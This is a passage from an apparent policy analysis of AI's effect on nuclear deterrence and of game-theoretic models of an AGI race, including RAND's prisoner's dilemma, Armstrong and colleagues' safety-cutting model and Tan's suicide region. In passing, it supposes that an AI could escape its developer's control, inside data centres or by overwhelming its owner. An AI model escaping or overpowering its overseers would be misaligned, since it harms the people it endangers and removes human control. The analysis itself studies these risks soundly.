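To stop a large attack, a defence must detect the launches, track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads and hit them, all within about 30 minutes. AI could predict the missiles' paths, help separate warheads from decoys and speed up the design of lighter interceptors. But AI would have to learn what a rival's decoys look like, and the rival can hide them or stage misleading missile tests. In the podcast interview, Winter-Levy estimated that a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would not stop Russia's.

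Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. He explains the problem using the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, and describes a case in which an interceptor costs $100,000.

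Pimpale's numbers don't support such a large change. A tenfold saving would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 49 and 70 per cent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the interceptor would still cost about $3 million to $5 million. He argues, plausibly, that components would become cheaper too, but AI would have to remove most of the production cost to reach even a tenfold saving. A much richer country might still choose to pay several times what its rival pays.

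The rival can also avoid the defence. Fearon points out that a perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or an underwater drone released near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, an uncrewed long-range nuclear torpedo.

### Disrupting command and communications

An attacker might leave a rival's weapons intact but stop anyone from firing them. According to Lalwani, the American system for detecting an attack and ordering a response has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Hackers with advanced AI might blind the sensors or block the orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain of the three routes. Recent progress is also most relevant to this route, since Anthropic's Mythos models can discover flaws in software. Pimpale thinks that outsiders are unlikely to take over a country's warning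 system outright, but that AI could help them confuse or delay its operators.

Governments can protect these systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, sending orders through several independent channels and using codes printed on paper. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon notes that even if the software works, the effect is temporary. The attacker must destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the effect ends.

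Silencing a government may not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would give local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the military leadership. Cutting off the Soviet leadership's communications during a nuclear attack could therefore have triggered retaliation.

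### Whether countermeasures would keep up

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A disarming attack would need thousands of steps to go right the first time. No one could rehearse it under real conditions, so even AGI would struggle to estimate the chance of success. The defender could respond in many ways, even without AGI of its own. For example, it could choose a submarine's route by tossing a coin, leaving the attacker's AI no pattern to predict. Fearon admits one exception, an AI that could control the minds of the people who run the weapons, and he has no answer to it.

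Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Fearon in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can say what superintelligence could do. They suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They argue that Fearon can list responses only to the threats he can imagine, and that superintelligence might detect submarines in a way no physicist has considered.

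This is a good reason to doubt that deterrence will last forever, but it isn't evidence that such a method exists. A leader would also have to trust the method. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Today a president would probably have doubts, though fewer if the same system had been right for years. Fearon adds that if AI's powers had no limits, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no safeguards could make it safe to trust even one's own government with them.

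A more practical objection is that countermeasures work only if a state can adopt them before its rival exploits the weakness. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine. Construction formally began in 2020, and the navy expects to finish in 2031. If AI packed decades of weapons research into a few years, a state might discover a weakness in its submarines long before it could build better ones.

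The attacker also needs time. Building thousands of interceptors or filling an ocean with sensors would take years, and rivals could watch the work and respond. Winter-Levy identifies a more dangerous case, in which AI suddenly gets better at analysing data a state already collects. The rival might see no sign of the change. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for missile defence and for submarines in the open ocean. It is weaker for missile trucks, which satellites already photograph, and for computer networks, where an intruder can stay hidden.

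### The Strategic Defense Initiative

A threat to a country's deterrent can change its behaviour even if it never becomes real. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. Many experts doubted that his Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as "Star Wars", could stop a full Soviet attack. Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to disarm the Soviet Union and block its retaliation. A leaky defence would work much better against such retaliation than against a full attack, because it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

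Soviet scientists advised their government that decoys and extra missiles could defeat the system for far less than the system would cost to build. Soviet leaders still treated it as a serious threat. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined its work on the system to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The following year Gorbachev dropped the laboratory condition for intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate them.

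The United States never fielded Brilliant Pebbles, the programme's plan for interceptors in space (Atlantic Council, 2017). Yet the prospect of such weapons had been an obstacle to a historic agreement. Fearon writes that Russia's later worries about American missile defence, and about the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, appear to have contributed to the development of weapons such as Poseidon.

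If a government hears that its rival's AI will soon find every submarine, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect it to build more warheads, put more of them on trucks and perhaps let the crews fire without waiting for orders. Its rival would then have more weapons to fear. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise American officials to be careful about calling AI a decisive weapon.

### Why a doubtful deterrent is dangerous in a crisis

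Fearon thinks that leaders are unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime just because AI has improved its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. A government is more likely to launch a pre-emptive attack (one meant to forestall an attack it believes is imminent) if it doubts that its weapons would survive an enemy strike.

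Suppose a leader counts a nuclear war in which both sides retaliate as a loss of 100, whoever starts it. Waiting is then better than firing first, because the war may never come. Now suppose the leader believes that AI would let the rival destroy all the country's weapons in a surprise attack. The country would suffer a nuclear attack and then have to surrender, which the leader counts as a loss of 200. Firing first still means a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is 200 multiplied by the probability that the rival attacks, so firing first looks better once that probability exceeds one half.

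These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds even if AI can't do what the leader fears. The rival can follow the same reasoning. Even if it has no plan to attack, it may conclude that the frightened country is about to fire, and prepare to fire first. The frightened country would then see those preparations as confirmation of its fears.

A frightened government might also adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles in silos, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Officers may have less time to make such judgements in future. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

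In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz predicts that states with little confidence in their second-strike capability will be the most tempted to automate parts of the process. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human involvement means and have no way to hold one another to it.

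Some ways of protecting a deterrent are much safer than others. Quieter submarines and better decoys make weapons more likely to survive an attack, so leaders can wait and check a warning before responding. Launch on warning leaves them only minutes to check, and if crews have the authority to fire, one mistaken officer could start a war.

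## When racing is the rational choice

A country with a secure nuclear deterrent may still want to reach AGI first, for faster growth, influence over technical standards or military advantages short of conquest. But a country that rushes is more likely to lose control of its AI or frighten a rival into war. Whether racing makes sense depends on how a government weighs those dangers against the harm of coming second, and on what it expects its rival to do.

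### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to a game between two states. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The game has three other rules:

- Exactly one state develops AGI. This first mover receives a payoff of A. The other state receives a smaller payoff, B, for adopting AGI later.
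- If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance falls to x, which is less than one half.
- If either state accelerates, both pay a cost, c, no matter who wins. It stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and war between great powers.

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a state that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c, so accelerating is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than c.

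If the rival accelerates, both states will suffer the loss c anyway. Accelerating in response restores the even odds without adding to that loss, so it is the better reply however large the danger.

When the gain from accelerating alone is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states accelerate. When c is larger, the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, as in the first version of the railway game between Britain and Russia.

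### An illustration with numbers

The following invented example changes one of RAND's assumptions. Rushed development harms both states only if the winner raced, so neither is harmed if a cautious state beats a racing one. The winner gains 10 and the other state gains 2. If both race or both are cautious, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8. If the winner raced, each state loses R, which is an average loss, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 50 gives an R of 5.

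If both states hold back, each expects 6, halfway between 10 and 2. If both race, each expects 6 − R. A lone racer expects 8.4 − 0.8R, and its cautious rival expects 3.6 − 0.8R. The tables give one state's payoffs, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

With R at 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| R = 2 | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 4 | 6.8 |
| State holds back | 2 | 6 |

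Racing is better in both columns, so both states race and get 4 when they could have had 6.

With R at 5, the game is a trust dilemma:

| R = 5 | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 1 | 4.4 |
| State holds back | −0.4 | 6 |

The best choice is now to match the rival. With R at 15, restraint is better whatever the rival does:

| R = 15 | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
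| State races | −9 | −3.6 |
| State holds back | −8.4 | 6 |

A state that holds back alone still does very badly here, but it has a 20 per cent chance of winning safely, and it would lose that chance by racing.

If its rival is restrained, a state does better by racing only if 8.4 − 0.8R is more than 6, which means R must be below 3. If its rival races, the state does better by racing only if 6 − R is more than 3.6 − 0.8R, which means R must be below 12. When R is between 3 and 12, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

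In that middle range, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. Racing becomes the better choice once that probability exceeds 33 per cent when R is 4, 53 per cent when R is 5, and 93 per cent when R is 10. A government that sees great danger in a race can therefore choose not to race even if it thinks its rival probably will.

### What repetition adds

States choose their pace repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. If it doesn't, the states collect the returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again.

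These interim returns can undermine restraint. With the illustration's prizes and odds, restraint is stable under RAND's original rule when c exceeds 2.4. Suppose c is 5 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. If a lone accelerator earns 0.5 more in each of those rounds than it would under mutual restraint, it gains an extra 4.5 on average. That is more than 2.6, the difference between the danger (5) and the value of a better chance of winning (2.4). The states may then race for commercial reasons, even though both think AGI is too dangerous to race for.

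Repetition can also make restraint possible where a single game would not. Suppose both states agree to hold back, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Let c be 2, which makes the single game a prisoner's dilemma, and ignore the interim returns. A state that cheats gains 2.4 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected gain is 0.24. Both states race after that round, so the cheating state also incurs the full loss of 2. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives within a single round is above 83 per cent.

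A round in this calculation lasts as long as the rival needs to notice cheating and react. The threat would deter much less if a state could hide an accelerated programme for years, or if AGI seemed only months away. It also fails if both states know which round will be the last. Neither has any reason to hold back in that round, so holding back in the round before can't bring about restraint in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

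### Why analysts disagree about the game

Advocates of racing and their critics mostly disagree about the numbers. In the illustration, the payoffs for first and second place affect the choice only through the gap between them, which is 8. If the first mover's prize rises from 10 to 50, racing is the better choice against any rival until R reaches 18, and restraint is the better choice against every rival only once R passes 72. The result is the same if the prize stays at 10 but the loser ends up with −38, perhaps because it expects subjugation. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can thus turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger stays the same. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies that second place is worth almost nothing.

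Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it as four claims: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be. They also give arguments that make a race look less bad. Alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers intend, may need very capable AI both as a subject of study and as a research assistant. If so, slowing down would delay the safety work too, and R would be smaller than it seems. AGI might also cure diseases and raise incomes, which makes mutual delay less attractive.

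Some models leave the danger out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. Because the formula has no term for an accident that harms both, the prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from the definition.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that advocates can't raise the prize without also raising the danger. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

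1. War: a rival that sees the advantage coming has reason to attack the project before it is finished.
2. Loss of control: an AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner. The advantage probably requires very sudden progress, which would leave little time to develop controls.
3. Concentrated power: whoever controls the AI could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

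In the illustration, the type of dilemma depends heavily on whether the danger rises with the prize. With a prize of 10 and an R of 5, the states face a trust dilemma. Raising only the prize, to 50, produces a prisoner's dilemma, but if R also rises fivefold, to 25, the trust dilemma returns. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its cautious rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will race. They chose the numbers to represent a trust dilemma and did not estimate them from evidence.

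Katzke and Futerman use another example to explain why a state that wants to survive might still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own project would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they abstain. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, building carries half the risk of abstaining. Abstaining would become safer if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect verification could be enough to achieve this.

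Robin Young reached a similar conclusion in a January 2025 paper. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says that Young, like Katzke and Futerman, sees a trust dilemma because a race maximises threats such as great-power war and loss of control.

The argument is strong against anyone who believes AI will give a decisive advantage but treats it as easy to control. It is weaker as a prediction, because it holds only if both governments recognise the danger. If American leaders put R at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 2, China will race whatever the United States does. American leaders who know this will race too, although they would prefer mutual restraint. A leader who expects to control the AI personally may also welcome the concentration of power.

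### If the rival is sure to deploy

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large shared danger may not stop a race. In Tan's model, the leader pays a cost to deploy AGI. If the AGI is safe, the leader gains a large prize and the follower gains little or nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose that deployment lowers the leader's payoff by 1, a safe AGI is worth 10 to the leader and nothing to the follower, and the chance that it is safe is only 20 per cent. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 15. The leader expects to gain 2 from a safe AGI, lose 12 from a catastrophe and lose 1 from deployment, for a total of −11. The follower expects −12. Each state would therefore rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If the catastrophe lowered each state's payoff by 1,000, leading would still be better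 by exactly 1, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both.

The danger of an AGI catastrophe can speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. By its estimate, deploying first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and this reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. If both states reason this way, each will hurry to deploy first because it thinks that is safer.

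These results depend on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. Tan adds that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while this one covers the final decision to deploy. A government that shares Katzke and Futerman's fears therefore has good reason to seek an agreement before its rival is ready to deploy.

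### Whether speed could make the world safer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make the world more stable, whereas most of these models treat speed as a source of danger. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have built or what they intend to do with it, and that faster development would shorten this period. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

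AGI might also help rivals understand each other once it arrived. Kreps imagines governments and companies using it to simulate crises, for instance to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect other economies. They could keep their systems private but agree on common ways to test them and report the results. If rivals' forecasts partly converged, each would be less likely to misread the other.

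Whether racing reduces the total risk depends on how much danger it adds each year. Suppose each year of ambiguity carries a 2 per cent chance of war. The total chance is about 33 per cent over 20 years and about 18 per cent over ten. But if racing doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, ten years of racing carry about the same total risk as 20 years at the slower pace. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, so he expects racing to add a lot of danger.

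Kreps's argument also depends on rivals seeing enough of each other's progress, through published test results or the size of computing projects, to keep their expectations realistic. She admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. The Cold War suggests that openness matters more than speed. In the late 1950s, both countries' rapid missile programmes encouraged many Americans to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Satellite photographs corrected the error in 1961.

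In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives within three to five years, as some AI developers expect, there is a much shorter period of ambiguity left to reduce, and less time to agree on common tests.

### Models from 2026

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) builds a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first, a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others.

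Repeated play thus has a different effect in Root's sequence than it can have in the model by Abraham and colleagues, perhaps partly because of wonder weapons. The threat of future punishment deters a state from cheating only if it believes its victim will still be able to punish it. A state that expects to gain a decisive weapon may not believe that.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses to work on safety removes this chance but loses speed. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the value of a safe win, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

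| Conditions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70 per cent of the advantage, low uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because it makes racing less effective. If one state races while an equal rival pauses, its chance of beating that rival is about 82 per cent when uncertainty is low and about 68 per cent when it is moderate. Racing is also less attractive when winning is worth less.

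The states may also be unequal. Suppose that the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Pausing cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning to 62 per cent, but the frontrunner accepts this to avoid a greater risk of catastrophe. The laggard has little to lose, and racing triples its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. This result suggests that a cautious leader can't count on a weaker rival to follow its example.

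The thresholds look low for a catastrophe that could include human extinction, but they depend on the 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. At a 5 per cent risk from racing, their formulas would raise the first threshold in the table's top row from 1.6 to 2.9. The pause is also limited, because two pausing states still compete and one of them eventually wins safely. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than a lasting ban. Since each state chooses only once, the model also can't show when a pause would break down.

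Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control of AI would be. Their evidence includes expert warnings, opinion polls, the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and concern among researchers and voters affects the game only if leaders share it.

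### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

American leaders faced a similar choice after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. In October the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it.

As Jervis observed, the main disagreement was over how much harm coming second would do, which in the RAND model is the gap between A and B. Most of the advisers thought that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. They also doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Harry Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

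Two of the advisers, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, thought the situation was closer to a trust dilemma. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They expected American instruments to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, so the United States could then respond.

Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb for only a few minutes on 31 January 1950. By a later account, he asked whether the Russians could build it. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice but to go ahead, and he announced the decision the same day. But in a trust dilemma, the right choice depends on what the Soviet Union would do if the United States held back, and its ability to build the bomb did not settle that.

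The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that Stalin's government would have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, an American offer of restraint would have failed, and racing was probably the best reply even in a trust dilemma.

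Truman could not have known this, and the United States might have lost little by testing Soviet intentions. It already had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and an American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test from its fallout a few months earlier. The main risk in Fermi and Rabi's proposal was that Soviet scientists could work in secret until their first test, by which time the United States might have been several years behind.

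## How competition leads states to accept danger

A government that has decided to race must still decide how much danger to accept. It could test its AGI for another year, or skip the tests and finish sooner. Skipping them makes an accident more likely but losing to a rival less likely.

A government deciding whether to skip safety tests gives little weight to harm to other countries. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to each of five countries, including its own. The expected harm to its own country is 2 units. If skipping the tests also raises its chance of winning the race by ten percentage points, and winning is worth 30 units more than losing, its expected gain is 3 units. It therefore skips the tests, although the expected harm to the five countries together is 10 units.

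The American atomic bomb project involved a similar choice. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that his team showed this was unlikely, but that he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. The paper attributes the government's preference for speed partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the early haste better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months before.

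### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. The competing teams could be companies or states.

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
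4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The letter µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which could overcome almost any gap in skill when µ is 1 but few gaps when µ is 10.

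Suppose two teams compete and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between the teams. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra percentage point of disaster risk. The gain and loss balance when s equals µ/(2e). With µ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity leads both teams to choose complete safety.

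With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and each team now expects to win only one time in five.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
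|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose by being careless. Once it learns its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 would accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. Strong teams are more careful, and they usually win.

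When both teams' capabilities are known, close races are the dangerous ones. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.35, and would accept that risk because, with full enmity, the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.25, so that the rival could not get ahead even by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

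Close races are also more common than races between two weak teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk exceeds 75 per cent only when both capabilities are below 0.5, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. If each team knows both capabilities, the risk is that high whenever the gap between them is below 0.25, which happens about 23 per cent of the time.

The last row of the table is an exception. With less enmity, a team that knows it is slightly behind has less reason to take risks, so the leader can take more precautions. A weak team that doesn't know how capable its rival is still takes large risks.

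### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number m that they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6, and 98 per cent when m is 20. In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, letting both states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners helps a state so little that even close rivals are careful, and states that see a wide gap between them compete less.

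They support the model with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet exaggeration encouraged the United States to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles, so it built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the space race, the Soviet lead was real, small and public. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme higher priority. An American launch attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. These cases show that information changes how fast states move, but they are weak evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them less carefully.

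The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they greatly increased spending. A race for AGI may likewise become more dangerous once governments are confident they know how to build it.

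A state's position in the race also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard with little capability, or only moderate hostility towards the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard will use it even while behind, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Slowing a rival down could therefore backfire if the rival stays behind but close enough to use the risky technology. They also find that safer technology may not reduce the total danger, because states may respond by deploying versions they had previously thought too risky.

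### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks how valuable a prize must be before a state acts, and compares a nuclear first strike with the deployment of AGI. For the nuclear case, the threshold is:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

- V is the value of the prize if the action succeeds, and V* is the value at which acting and waiting are equally good.
- I is the cost of acting, which the state pays whatever happens.
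- D is the loss that each state suffers in a disaster.
- π is the probability of success. For a nuclear strike, success means destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate. For AGI, it means that the system is safe.

A state that strikes expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that waits expects 0, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. The threshold is the value of V at which the two payoffs are equal.

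If the winner takes the whole prize, a state that deploys AGI expects the same payoff as the attacker. A state that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because Tan again assumes that its rival will deploy instead. The disaster term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels and leaves an AI threshold of I/π.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The nuclear threshold is (10 + 20)/0.8, or 37.5, while the AI threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5. If D is 1,000 instead, the nuclear threshold rises to 262.5, but the AI threshold stays at 12.5.

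Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prize values for which a state deploys AGI even though it expects a loss. With D at 100, this range runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the prize is worth 30, a state expects to lose 6 by deploying and 20 by waiting. With D at 1,000, the region extends to 262.5.

The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons comes from the assumption that waiting doesn't lower the chance of disaster, not from any physical difference between them. A nuclear power that was certain its rival was about to fire would also gain little safety by waiting.

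### If the rival might wait

A simple extension of Tan's model shows how much this assumption matters. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. The threshold becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. With I at 10 and π at 0.8, it takes these values:

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
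| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

When D is 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back triples the threshold. The size of the disaster matters unless the state is certain its rival will deploy.

Leaders rarely have good grounds for such certainty. If Sakharov was right, Stalin would probably have built the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Company leaders have also said that their own choices depend on what their competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said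 an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### If the deploying state suffers more

Disaster might strike the deploying state first, for example if an AI escaped control inside its developer's data centres. If the deploying state loses an extra 50 in a disaster, Tan's AI threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. Being hit first would matter little if the harm soon spread to everyone, since a state gains little by suffering the same catastrophe slightly later.

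Tan suggests creating such a difference on purpose by requiring developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make a developer count both sides' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much when the potential loss is global ruin, so the method suits smaller disasters better. No authority could impose the deposit on the United States or China the way a government could impose it on a company.

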